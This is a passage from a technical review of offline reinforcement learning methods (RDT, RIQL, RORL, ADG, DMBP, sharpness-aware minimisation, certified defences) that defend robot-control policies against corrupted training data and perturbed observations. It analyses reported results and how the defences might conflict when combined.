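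The gain could be larger in a real task, where many readings partly duplicate one another, because noise in training would encourage the policy to rely on several readings instead of one. The gain could also be smaller, because false states harm a learner in other ways, such as by corrupting its Bellman targets.

Xu and colleagues ran the tests needed to check this. If false states provide useful practice, performance should decline less steeply when observations are perturbed after training with false states than after training with false rewards, where every recorded state is true. But they do not compare the two declines, and report only that RDT remained ahead in both cases. Four seeds would probably be too few to detect a difference as small as the one in the example anyway.

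Ayabe and colleagues tested the same idea for actions. Training in a perturbed environment is a common defence in online reinforcement learning, so they trained offline policies for simulated walking robots on datasets with added action perturbations. This did not significantly improve the policies' robustness to action perturbations at deployment. They also found that robustness depended on how much of the range of states and actions the dataset covered. Their result does not settle the question for observations, because perturbing an observation changes the policy's input rather than directly changing the robot's action.

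### How severe were the perturbations?

Both of Xu and colleagues' attacks were fairly weak for their scale of 0.5, even though the RORL experiments stopped at 0.3.

The action-difference attack chooses the best of 50 random points, and random search becomes less effective as the number of dimensions grows. A Kitchen state has 60. If an action depended equally on all 60 readings and changed in proportion to the error in each, the worst perturbation would push every reading to its limit, with all the errors moving the action the same way. In a random perturbation, most of the errors would cancel out. A single draw would move the action by about 6% of the maximum on average, and the best of 50 would reach about 19%. With Hopper's 11 readings, the best of 50 would reach more than 40%.

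A gradient search would come much closer to the maximum, but Xu and colleagues did not use the stronger, mixed-order version of the attack from the RORL experiments.

The attack also targets the separate IQL policy rather than the policy under test, and the observation that most disrupts the IQL policy may hardly affect another. RIQL is built on IQL and may share some of its weaknesses, while DT and RDT are transformers that learn differently. The attack could therefore have harmed RIQL more than RDT.

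RDT has another advantage against this attacker because it bases each action on the last 20 steps, while the IQL policy uses only the current state. An attacker designed for RDT could coordinate its errors across several steps, for example by shifting the same reading in the same direction each time.

The units of the perturbation scale are uncertain too. Xu and colleagues follow the RORL protocol, in which the scale is in standard deviations, but their description of the attacks gives only the radius of the permitted region. If they applied the scale to raw readings instead, 0.5 would be large for some readings and tiny for others.

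RDT's stability is therefore good evidence that it can withstand sensor noise and attackers without access to the policy, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand an attacker who can study RDT.

### Who chose the settings?

Xu and colleagues tuned RDT less finely than Yang, Zhong and colleagues had tuned RIQL. They used one group of settings for all three Kitchen datasets and another for all three Adroit tasks, but still varied the settings according to which entry was corrupted.

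For actions on Adroit, the preprint lists a β of 0.1 for the Gaussian weighting when states are corrupted and 10 when actions are corrupted, so a recorded action with a prediction error of 0.5 keeps 98% of its weight in the first case and 8% in the second. The threshold for correcting an action ranges from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean error on Kitchen to 6 on Adroit.

Xu and colleagues reused RDT's settings from random corruption for adversarial corruption, and RDT still did best on average. The same settings can evidently work when the data is corrupted in a different way, but this does not help a user who cannot tell whether the states or the actions are corrupted.

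Researchers can choose the settings by running each candidate policy in a clean simulator and keeping the best. A hospital or robotics company that uses offline learning because experiments are dangerous cannot do this. It could test the candidates on held-out data, but that is less reliable when those data may be corrupted too.

Choosing the right amount of smoothing is even harder in the joint setting, because it depends on the perturbations the policy will face after deployment. RORL's published settings already differ among HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and none is an obvious choice for a robot arm with 60 readings. A poor choice could be a third reason for RORL's failure.

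Scores for the same method can differ greatly even within one research group. In an early version of the RDT preprint, RIQL averages 12.6 on Adroit with randomly corrupted actions, while in Xu and colleagues' later results it averages 39.6. Behaviour cloning's score on Kitchen with false states fell from 39.9 to 16.8. RDT's score on the same Kitchen datasets hardly changed (43.1 and 43.8), so its lead over behaviour cloning grew from 3 points to 27. The corruption rate and scale were the same in both versions.

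RDT had the highest overall average in both versions, so its first place is more certain than the size of its lead. RORL's result is less certain because it comes from a single set of runs on tasks where similar methods score near 0, and there is no clean-data score to compare it with.

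## Which mechanisms help against both threats?

Adding noise to inputs, dropout and denoising could each help with both corrupted training data and perturbed observations, but each has been tested mostly against one threat, and a benefit against the other is only plausible. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a change to the optimiser, raises scores after training on corrupted data, but there is little reason to expect it to help with perturbed observations. The best-known certified defences each cover one threat, but they work similarly enough that a single certificate could in principle cover both.

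### Noisy inputs

In behaviour cloning, random state corruption changes a record in the same way as noise augmentation, which deliberately adds noise to clean states during training. It may therefore also smooth the cloned policy.

Christopher Bishop explained the link between noise and smoothness in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Let f(s) be a network's output and y its target, and add noise to s with mean zero and variance σ² in every dimension. If the noise is small, the average squared error is about

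(f(s) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(s)‖² + σ²(f(s) − y)∇²f(s)

where ∇f measures how steeply the output changes with the input, and ∇²f measures curvature. The last term averages out to about zero once the network predicts the mean target for each state. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steepness, so noise has much the same effect as an explicit smoothing loss, except that it penalises the average change in the action instead of the worst one.

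The usual corruption protocol adds an average variance of 0.1 per dimension, as much as adding uniform noise of up to 0.55 standard deviations to every state. That is slightly more than the largest perturbation in the joint experiment, and too large for Bishop's approximation to be accurate. Corruption is also less effective for training than augmentation, which draws fresh noise each time it uses a record. A corrupted state stays the same throughout training, so a flexible network can memorise it.

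Behaviour cloning's performance fell very little in the RIQL benchmark when states in the training data were randomly corrupted. But the agents had accurate observations at deployment, so the result shows only that the noise in training did little harm.

Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg (2021), in *S4RL*, applied augmentation to offline Q-learning. They made two altered copies of each state and averaged the Q-values over the copies, both in the estimate and in the Bellman target. They tried seven kinds of alteration on top of CQL, with these average scores over 12 MuJoCo datasets:

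| Alteration | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (plain CQL) | 50.0 |
| Shift along the gradient of the Q-function's loss | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 60.6 |
| Uniform noise | 59.7 |
| Blend with the next state | 56.7 |
| Random rescaling | 51.6 |
| Swap of two similar readings | 47.7 |
| One reading set to zero | 45.3 |

These scores are for clean data and accurate observations, so they show that augmentation helps ordinary offline learning, not that it protects against either threat. The noise was also tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. On five robot-arm tasks, Sinha and colleagues found that noise of 0.0001 raised CQL's average success rate from 39% to 54%, while noise of 0.01 lowered it to 32%. They explain that augmentation relies on the reward being nearly the same in the altered state, which stops being true when the alteration is large. Standard corruption moves a reading by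 up to one standard deviation, which is probably hundreds of times more noise than S4RL uses, even allowing for different units.

Q-learning has a further problem with corrupted data. Augmentation starts from the true next state, but a corrupted dataset can contain only a false one. Because the Bellman target depends on the next state, the noise affects the label as well as the input, and it does not average out. For example, if a hopper is close to its best posture, shifting the recorded state in either direction lowers the target.

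Suppose that 30% of next states are false and that the Q-function assigns them 90% of their true value. The average target for our hopper becomes 3 + 0.99 × 0.97 × V, where V is the estimated value of staying on course. With repeated updates, V converges to about 76 instead of 300, as if the discount factor were 0.96. Real errors vary much more from record to record, which produces the heavy-tailed targets that Yang, Zhong and colleagues designed RIQL to handle. Xu and colleagues also cite the next state in the target to explain why corrupted states hurt RIQL and UWMSG much more than the Decision Transformer (DT).

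The link between noise and smoothing should not hold for adversarial noise, even in behaviour cloning. Bishop's formula assumes that the noise averages to zero, but an attacker can shift the states in a chosen direction. If every corrupted state leans 0.1 radians further forward than the true one, the cloned policy will respond to each posture with the action for a posture 0.1 radians further back, even when its sensors are accurate.

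In practice, adversarial corruption of the states did no more damage than random corruption on Xu and colleagues' small datasets. Behaviour cloning averaged 27.2 with random corruption and 31.2 with adversarial corruption, and DT averaged 46.0 and 48.4. One possible reason is that the most harmful direction differs from state to state, so many of the errors still cancel.

### Dropout and normalisation

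Embedding dropout, one of the defences in the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), works like noise augmentation inside the network. Suppose the output is a weighted sum Σ wⱼhⱼ of features hⱼ. Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average the same. This adds

[p/(1 − p)] Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

to the average squared error. The penalty favours spreading weight over several features. If two features both equal the hopper's lean, weights of 1 and 0 give the same output as weights of ½ and ½, but the second choice halves the penalty.

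Spreading the weight across the two features helps against both threats. A false value in one of them, whether in the training data or at deployment, moves the output half as far. Independent noise in both features produces half the variance in the output. But an attacker who shifts both features by 0.1 in the same direction still moves the output by 0.1. Dropout should therefore protect better against random noise than against a targeted attack.

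RDT also applies dropout to the embedding rather than to the sensor readings. A single reading may affect many of the numbers in the embedding, and the network can then spread its weight over those numbers while still depending entirely on that reading.

Dropping the readings themselves would address this, but it has worked badly. In the S4RL experiments, setting one reading to zero lowered CQL's score, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to losing information such as joint velocity. Dropout inside the Q-network at a rate of 0.3 lowered success on all five robot-arm tasks, from an average of 39% to 31%.

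Dropout may suit RDT better because RDT's input covers 20 steps of history, which makes it more redundant, and because RDT has no Bellman targets for dropout to add noise to. But Xu and colleagues found that a rate of 0.1 helped with corrupted actions, while rates of 0.5 or more could hurt. They measured dropout's separate effect, like that of RDT's other parts, only with accurate observations.

Normalising observations helped with corrupted data in the RIQL ablations. It has no obvious benefit for perturbed observations. The standard attacks already scale the perturbation to each reading's standard deviation, so a normalised input still moves by the full amount. Normalisation could help indirectly by stopping the network from becoming very sensitive to readings with large units.

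It also depends on a mean and standard deviation computed from the suspect dataset. The usual random corruption does little harm, since it increases the standard deviation by only about 5%. Gross logging errors are more dangerous. If one in a thousand values of an observation dimension is stuck at 1,000 standard deviations, the estimated standard deviation is about 32 times too large, and the policy receives that dimension's normal values at about a thirtieth of their proper size. Using the median and interquartile range instead would avoid this.

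### Denoising

A denoiser estimates the true state before anything else uses it. That would help with either threat, and researchers have built diffusion-based denoisers for both.

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) places a diffusion model between the sensors and the policy at deployment. At each step, the model estimates the actual state from the perturbed observation, the last action and the states it recently reconstructed. The policy, which can be trained with any offline method, acts on that estimate. In their slides, Yang and Xu criticise smooth policies as overconservative and sensitive to the scale of the noise.

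DMBP is also sensitive to the scale of the noise. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, which uses DMBP as a component, the user has to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and scale of noise. A straightforward version of DMBP also does poorly without the true state at the start of each episode. That paper studies observations shifted by an offset that changes over time, so it uses a separate forecasting model to estimate and remove the offset before DMBP removes the remaining noise.

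*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses a similar denoiser for agents based on DQN, a form of Q-learning for discrete actions. The denoiser reduced the distance between true and perturbed states at all three attack strengths. However, the paper compares the denoised perturbed state with a denoised copy of the true state, which weakens this evidence because a model that blurred all states together would also do well. The agent needed enough diffusion steps for good robustness, and extra steps slowed it down without lowering its return.

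ADG, the method of Liu and colleagues, repairs the dataset instead. Its requirements are almost the opposite of DMBP's:

| | DMBP | ADG |
|---|---|---|
| What it repairs | Each observation as it arrives | Recorded states, or states, actions and rewards together |
| What has to be clean | The training data and, in the basic version, the first state | Enough of the records, without knowing which |
| What it can look at | Earlier steps | Five steps on either side |
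| What the user sets | Diffusion steps for each noise type and scale | Mostly the same settings for all tasks |

ADG can learn from a partly corrupted dataset because its first model trains only on heavily noised copies of the records. A noised copy of a record x is √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. If a record already contains corruption with standard deviation ι, the ratio of that corruption to the added noise is

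R = ι²ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)

measured in variance. The divergence between the noised clean record and the noised corrupted one is ½[log(1 + R) + 1/(1 + R) − 1] for each number in the record. With the usual corruption, ι² is 1/3. At ᾱ = 0.9, R is 3 and the divergence is 0.32. At ᾱ = 0.5, R is 0.33 and the divergence is only 0.02, so the model can train on both kinds of record almost as if they were all clean.

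But R also determines how well ADG can detect corruption. Liu and colleagues show that the expected gap between the noise estimates for corrupted and clean records is proportional to R. More added noise therefore makes training safer and detection harder. They started at step 30 of 100, which missed fewer corrupted records than starting at step 15 or 50.

The proof assumes Gaussian corruption, but the main experiments use uniform or adversarial corruption. With random corruption, ADG produced these average scores over 12 MuJoCo, Kitchen and Adroit datasets:

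| Learner | False states | After repair | False states, actions and rewards | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| DT | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

After the repair, DT does as well as RDT when only the states are corrupted, so RDT's own defences add nothing there. They still add almost 15 points when all three entries are corrupted. Repair also takes little computing time. On Walker2d, ADG took 0.78 hours on one graphics processor, while training IQL took 3.9 hours.

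ADG succeeded with states, whereas Xu and colleagues failed to correct them. Performance dropped when they tried it on a version of DT that also predicts states. Adding state prediction alone had already lowered DT's scores on Kitchen and Adroit.

Xu and colleagues replaced a suspect state with a prediction from earlier steps, whereas ADG starts from the suspect state and also uses later steps. Suppose the errors of a false reading and a prediction are independent, with variances of 0.33 and 0.30. Replacing the reading with the prediction barely reduces the error variance, and it adds error whenever the reading was correct. The best weighted average of the two has an error variance of 1/(1/0.33 + 1/0.30), or about 0.16.

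The obvious way to protect against both threats is to repair the dataset with ADG and then train DMBP on the result. This would give DMBP the cleaner data it needs, but the data would still contain the corrupted records that ADG misses. Liu and colleagues warn that even a little noise in the training set can lead an ordinary diffusion model to overfit to it. They tested repaired datasets only with accurate observations, so how well the combination works is unknown. ADG's own denoiser could not replace DMBP without retraining, because it relies on five later steps that are not available at deployment.

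### Sharpness-aware minimisation

An ordinary optimiser moves a network's weights θ down the gradient g of the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves them up the gradient by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Each update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. SAM favours flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly.

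Xu and Chen suspected that corrupted data creates sharp minima, so they added SAM to IQL and RIQL. The averages below cover three MuJoCo tasks, each with either corrupted states or a mixture of corrupted states, actions and rewards.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all 12 tests. RIQL's score fell in 4 of 12, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper with adversarial mixed corruption, although Xu and Chen describe its gains as consistent. IQL's average gain under adversarial corruption is 13.6 points, but it is 8.5 without one result, a rise from 16.3 to 55.3 on Hopper with a standard deviation of 27.9 over three seeds. Xu and Chen chose ρ separately for each task and type of attack, which again favours their method.

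They did not test SAM with perturbed observations. SAM looks for minima where the loss is flat with respect to the weights, and a network at such a minimum can still be sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Their argument that small changes in the input data can cause large errors in value estimates at a sharp minimum might suggest that SAM would help, but it doesn't establish this.

A policy f(s) = ws that should output ks has an average squared loss of (w − k)² E[s²], where E[s²] is the average squared state. The curvature of this loss in w is 2E[s²], which doesn't depend on k. The loss is therefore equally flat around the correct policies for k = 1 and k = 100, even though the policy for k = 100 reacts 100 times as strongly to an observation error.

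In deeper networks, tolerance of weight changes brings some tolerance of observation errors, because an observation error changes the first layer's output in a way that some change in that layer's weights would also produce. But the larger the weights, the smaller the error the network tolerates. The protection is also limited because SAM applies a single weight change to a whole batch of records, while an attacker can choose a different error for every observation.

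Xu and Chen's version has an even weaker connection to deployment, because they apply SAM only to the value function V. IQL uses V to weight each recorded action during training, and the trained policy runs without it. On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, applying SAM to V raised RIQL's score from 26.0 to 29.0, averaged over four values of ρ. Applying it instead to the policy, the network that receives the observations, lowered the score to 22.9.

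The plots show a smoother reward surface after training with SAM. The surface shows how the return varies with the policy's weights, so it is not evidence of smoothness with respect to the observations.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack smaller than a given size can change the agent's action, or push its return below a given level. Fan Wu, Linyi Li and colleagues published a certification method for each threat in 2022: *COPA* for corrupted training data and *CROP* for perturbed observations.

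COPA divides the dataset's trajectories into separate parts, trains a policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning action has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, an attacker has to change at least (n₁ − n₂)/2 votes to alter the result. For example, if 51 policies split 34 to 17, adding or removing up to 8 trajectories cannot change the action.

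CROP averages over noisy observations instead of policies. For each action, it averages Q(s + ε, a) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action cannot change as long as the observation error has a Euclidean length of less than

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

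where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.3, this is 0.068.

COPA and CROP both combine many outputs and limit how far an attack can move the combined result. They guarantee that the chosen action stays the same if the attack shifts each action's score by no more than half the winner's margin over the runner-up. COPA measures this margin in votes and CROP in transformed Q-values. Both methods can also bound the total return by searching through the action sequences an attacker could cause.

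The guarantees cover much smaller attacks than those in the usual experiments. If all 11 of Hopper's readings are wrong at once, a Euclidean length of 0.068 allows an error of only 0.02 in each, whereas the RORL tests go up to 0.3. A guarantee against 8 corrupted trajectories covers only 0.4% of the 2,041 in the standard Hopper medium-replay dataset. The usual corruption protocol alters 30% of individual transitions, which puts false records in almost every trajectory, so COPA can't guarantee anything. Dividing the data into more parts would allow more votes, but each policy would have less data to learn from. Both methods also choose from a fixed list of actions, as in Atari games, while Hopper's torques are continuous.

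*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removes the last restriction and certifies robustness against much larger attacks, though still only attacks on the training data. It uses differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no small group of records can change the distribution of learned policies by much. The paper reports a guarantee that return falls by at most 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

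Combining COPA's vote with CROP's averaging would give a certificate for both threats at once. Each of the 51 policies would average over noisy observations before voting, so each vote would have a radius within which no perturbation could change it. Suppose that 4 of the 34 winning votes have a radius smaller than the perturbation. In the worst case, those 4 go to the runner-up, the vote becomes 30 to 21, and the action is safe from 4 added or removed trajectories instead of 8. But an observation error affects all the policies at once, so a slightly larger perturbation could change many votes and leave no guarantee. The method would also need a lot of computation, because with 1,000 noisy copies of the observation per policy, a single decision would take 51,000 network evaluations.

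## Where do the two kinds of defence work against each other?

Combining RORL's defences with those of RIQL or RDT would create four conflicts. RORL's policy follows a Q-function that corruption can make badly wrong, and smoothing spreads a false value to nearby states. The two kinds of defence also treat uncertainty differently, and some corruption defences discount the hard examples that adversarial training is designed to create. Researchers have measured some of the causes, such as the collapse of Q-ensembles on corrupted data. The conflicts are mostly inferences from how the algorithms work, because nobody seems to have published such a combination.

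### Following the Q-function or copying actions

RORL trains its policy by gradient ascent on the lowest of ten Q-values. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found this kind of training fragile on corrupted data. IQL's score fell almost to zero when its policy followed the Q-function's gradient instead of copying recorded actions. Policy smoothing does not solve this problem, because if the Q-function gives the wrong action the highest value throughout a neighbourhood, a smooth policy will choose that action everywhere there.

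But policy smoothing doesn't need gradient ascent. The penalty only compares the policy's outputs in two states, so a learner could add it to weighted imitation. With the deterministic policies that Yang, Zhong and colleagues use by default, the loss for one record would be

w (a − π(s))² + κ (π(s) − π(ŝ))²

where w is the record's imitation weight, a is its action, ŝ is the neighbouring state where the policy's action differs most, and κ sets the strength of smoothing.

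Smoothing would then affect some records much more than others. If the policy's action at the neighbouring state ŝ stays fixed at b, the loss is smallest when π(s) = (wa + κb)/(w + κ). With κ = 1, the recorded action a makes up 82% of π(s) for a record with a weight of 4.5, but only 18% for one with a weight of 0.22, and the rest comes from b. This stronger smoothing of the low-weight record would help if the record is false, but would hurt if it is true and s needs a different action from ŝ.

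Researchers have tried parts of this combination, but on clean data. Yang, Bai and colleagues added smoothing to IQL and saw little gain. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* tested two kinds of smoothing on plain behaviour cloning, with 100 expert trajectories per task. One was SR²L's penalty on nearby states, which resembles RORL's, and the other limited the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The table gives average returns with true observations and under the most damaging of three kinds of noise. The noise scale was 0.10 for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 0.03 for the other tasks.

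| Task | Plain: true / worst | SR²L: true / worst | Lipschitz limit: true / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 / 889 | 3,182 / 873 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,418 / 1,379 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,449 / 2,430 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 / 186 | 440 / 177 | 473 / 207 |

SR²L's penalty made almost no difference under the worst noise. The Lipschitz limit raised the worst return by 11% to 63%, and lowered the return with true observations by at most about 2%. So imitation can benefit from smoothing, depending on the kind.

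Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the policy of TD3+BC, which mixes gradient ascent with imitation. Over nine datasets, this raised the average score under attack from 53 to 57, far below the 87 that the undefended policy scored without an attack. They tried five smoothing strengths and reported the best. On the three medium-replay datasets, smoothing raised the average score under the action-difference attack from 30.8 to 32.6 but lowered the average under the minimum-Q attack from 21.0 to 18.9.

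*A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar design. It keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour at both recorded and slightly altered states, to encourage smooth behaviour in states missing from the dataset.

No one seems to have published a test of smoothed versions of IQL or RIQL on corrupted data. The experiment would take fairly little work, since the code for both RORL and RIQL is public.

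### How smoothing spreads a false value

Q-smoothing pulls the values of neighbouring states together, so it can also pull a correct value towards a false one. Suppose the dataset contains two nearby states with the same action, and both have a true value of 300. A false next state gives the first record a target of 43. The learner chooses values q₁ and q₂ to minimise

(q₁ − 43)² + (q₂ − 300)² + λ(q₁ − q₂)²

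The two values always add up to 343, and the gap between them is 257/(1 + 2λ).

| Smoothing weight λ | Value of the corrupted record | Value of the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 43.03 | 299.97 |
| 1 | 129 | 214 |
| Very large | 171.5 | 171.5 |

At λ = 1, the estimated value of the clean record falls by 86, from 300 to 214. The error then spreads to earlier states through the Bellman targets. A state that leads to the clean one with a reward of 3 gets a target of 3 + 0.99 × 214, or about 215, instead of 300.

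Smoothing also brings the corrupted record 86 points closer to the truth. The total squared error falls from about 66,000 to 36,700, because smoothing replaces one large error with two smaller ones. Whether that improves the policy depends on which of the two states the policy visits more often.

RORL gives Q-smoothing a weight of 0.0001, which lowers the clean value by only 0.03, so this conflict is unlikely to explain much of RORL's failure on corrupted data. It would matter more for a method that relied more on Q-smoothing.

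RORL's loss penalises overestimates at neighbouring states four times as heavily as underestimates, so falsely low values would spread to those states more strongly than falsely high ones. Falsely low values are also the more likely error when an agent is doing well, because most false next states then look worse than the true ones.

Policy smoothing could spread false actions in the same way, and RORL gives this smoothing a much larger weight, between 0.1 and 1. If a behaviour-cloning policy learned from two neighbouring records with torques of 0.5 (true) and 0.9 (false), then with a smoothing weight of 1 it would output about 0.63 for the true record and 0.77 for the false one.

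Experimental evidence is limited. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* reports that false observations distort Bellman targets and hinder value learning, but this happens with or without smoothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that Q-smoothing did not help TD3+BC on medium-replay data, the kind that most corruption benchmarks use. With smoothing, the average score fell from 32.5 to 32.1 without an attack and from 21.0 to 18.8 under the minimum-Q attack. Their data were clean, so corruption cannot explain these drops.

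When Xu and Chen applied sharpness-aware minimisation to RIQL's Q-functions on corrupted HalfCheetah data, the score fell from 26.0 to 19.9 at the smallest search distance they tried. However, this method seeks flatness in the network's weights, which is not the same as smoothness across states.

A robust loss might turn this conflict into an advantage. The Huber loss can recover roughly the right value when true records outnumber false ones, but in Hopper that means pooling records from neighbouring states. A neural network already pools records to some extent, and smoothing could strengthen this effect. One true record and one false one are not enough, because neither is in the majority.

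### Two uses of uncertainty

RORL applies its uncertainty penalty outside the dataset and treats the recorded states as reference points, while RIQL penalises recorded transitions that may be corrupted. Yang, Zhong and colleagues describe penalising data inside the dataset, rather than outside it, as an essential difference from earlier ensemble methods.

When the dataset contains corrupted states, RORL fits a value at each false state, smooths the values around it, and draws out-of-distribution samples from the same neighbourhood. In the simplified linear analysis by Yang, Bai and colleagues, uncertainty depends only on which states and actions the dataset contains, not on whether the rewards and next states are true. Suppose one direction of the feature space starts with a coverage of 1 and an uncertainty of 1. Nine records in that direction raise the coverage to 10 and cut the uncertainty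 to 1/√10, or about 0.32, even if all nine are false.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that an ensemble's Q-functions disagreed more on corrupted records than on clean ones, so RORL's penalty for disagreement might catch some of the corruption. But Q-functions also tend to disagree about clean but rare records, such as one of a hopper leaning 0.19 radians and recovering. RIQL would give such a record less weight. A policy acting on perturbed observations ends up in awkward postures more often, so it may need those records. Giving them less weight could make the policy more robust to corruption but less robust to perturbation, although nobody seems to have measured this.

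RORL's use of the minimum causes another problem. If an ensemble's estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lower of two estimates is on average 0.56σ below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54σ below it. RIQL often uses five Q-functions with α = 0.25, which selects the second-lowest estimate, on average about 0.50σ below the mean.

These gaps build up through the Bellman targets, as they did for IQL under dynamics corruption. If corruption keeps σ at 3 and the discount factor is 0.99, the accumulated errors are about 169 for the minimum of two, 462 for the minimum of ten and 149 for RIQL's setting. With RORL's minimum of ten, a state with a true value of 300 would end up at −162. The real spread would change during training, so these figures only show how much faster the minimum of ten could fall. The decline is an inference for RORL, but EDAC, which also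 takes a minimum over an ensemble, averaged less than 1 under random dynamics corruption.

RORL could use a quantile or the median in its Bellman target instead of the minimum, and leave the rest of its pessimism to the out-of-distribution penalty. But the target depends on an action chosen by the current policy, and that action may be missing from the data. The minimum guards against overestimating that action's value. IQL's target avoids this problem because it uses only recorded actions.

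Replacing RORL's policy training with weighted imitation as well would remove the conflict, but it would also leave the out-of-distribution penalty with almost no effect. That penalty contributed most to RORL's robustness in the ablations on Walker2d. It lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions so that a policy trained to maximise Q-values avoids them, whereas a policy trained by imitation never searches for such actions. The defence would then rely mainly on policy smoothing, which may be one reason why smoothing did so little for IQL.

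### Discounting hard examples or creating them

Adversarial training moves a recorded state to the nearby point where the policy's error is largest, then trains the policy to output the recorded action there. Gaussian weighting in RDT instead gives high-error examples less weight, because it treats a large error as a sign of corruption.

How strongly a record pulls on the policy is proportional to its weight, exp(−βd²), times its prediction error d. With β = 1:

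| Prediction error | Weight | Weight × error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.037 |

If adversarial training raised the error from 0.2 to 2, the example would influence the policy a fifth as strongly as before. The conflict depends heavily on β. Xu and colleagues use a β of 1 on the MuJoCo tasks and 30 on Kitchen. At 30, an error of 0.5 would leave the example with a weight of about 0.0006.

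Adversarial examples could also impair RDT's data correction by raising the threshold for flagging an action. Suppose ordinary errors have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold six standard deviations above the mean is 0.8. If half of each batch consisted of adversarial examples with a mean error of 1 and the same standard deviation, the threshold for the whole batch would rise to about 3.1. Many corrupted actions would then escape correction.

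The obvious remedy is to calculate each weight from the error at the recorded state and use that weight for the adversarial copy too. A true record with an error of 0.2 would then keep a weight of 0.96 even if its adversarial copy had an error of 2. A false action with an error of 2 at the recorded state would get little weight at both the recorded state and the adversarial copy. The threshold for data correction could likewise depend only on errors at recorded states.

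Gaussian weighting works less well when the recorded state is false. Such a record pairs a wrong state with the right action, as an adversarial example does, so training on it could help prepare the policy for perturbed observations at deployment. But Gaussian weighting cannot distinguish it from a record with a false action, because both produce large errors. Xu and colleagues' settings are weak evidence for this explanation. They use a much lower β for false states than for false actions on Adroit, but the same β for both on MuJoCo and Kitchen.

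Policy smoothing avoids the conflict because its penalty compares the policy's outputs in two states and never uses the recorded action, so there is no suspicious label to down-weight. RIQL's imitation weights also avoid it, because they depend on estimated values, not on how badly the policy fits a record. The conflict is therefore mainly between adversarial training and weights based on prediction errors.

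### Lessons from image classification

Researchers studying similar interactions in image classification found in 2020 and 2021 that adversarial training protected classifiers from some kinds of poisoned data but made them more vulnerable to others.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who slightly alter training images but leave the labels correct. They proved that if no image moves by more than ε, a classifier's average loss on the original data is at most its adversarial loss on the altered data, when the defender also uses a radius of ε. This is because each original image lies within ε of its altered version, so the worst-case loss in that neighbourhood is at least as high as the loss on the original. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender's radius is smaller, and it becomes looser if the radius is larger.

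They explain the benefit with a two-class example that has one strong feature, with a mean of 1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak features, with means of 0.01 or −0.01. Every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, their formulas give the best classifier an accuracy of 92%. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.02 can reverse the sign of its mean, and a classifier trained on the shifted data is right only 50% of the time. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 stops the classifier from using the weak features, which raises its accuracy to 84%. In their experiments on standard image datasets, adversarial training also recovered much of the accuracy lost to several attacks.

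The proof also works for behaviour cloning with false states, using the recorded action as the label. But it bounds the imitation loss, not the return, and the usual corruption scale is far too large for the bound to be useful. In the earlier one-step task, where the right action is the sign of the state, one standard deviation is about 0.58. An adversary with that radius can make any positive state s look the same as the negative state s − 1 by showing the point halfway between them. The best defence is then to output 0 everywhere, which gives a loss of 1, whereas an undefended policy trained on clean data would have a loss of 0.

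The theorem requires correct labels, so it does not cover false actions. It also does not cover false rewards or next states in Q-learning, because those change the Bellman target, which acts as the label. Its most promising application would be to small, systematic errors in recorded states, such as slight sensor drift, when the policy learns by imitation.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to poisoning by training against a simulated poisoner. The paper reports that this defends better than ordinary adversarial training and reduces performance less. The method needs no clean data, but the defender must choose a limit on how far the attacker can alter an image. An offline reinforcement learning version would need a simulated attacker who lowers the return. However, the attackers in the usual benchmarks find harmful changes using a Q-function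 trained on clean data, which a defender with a suspect dataset does not have.

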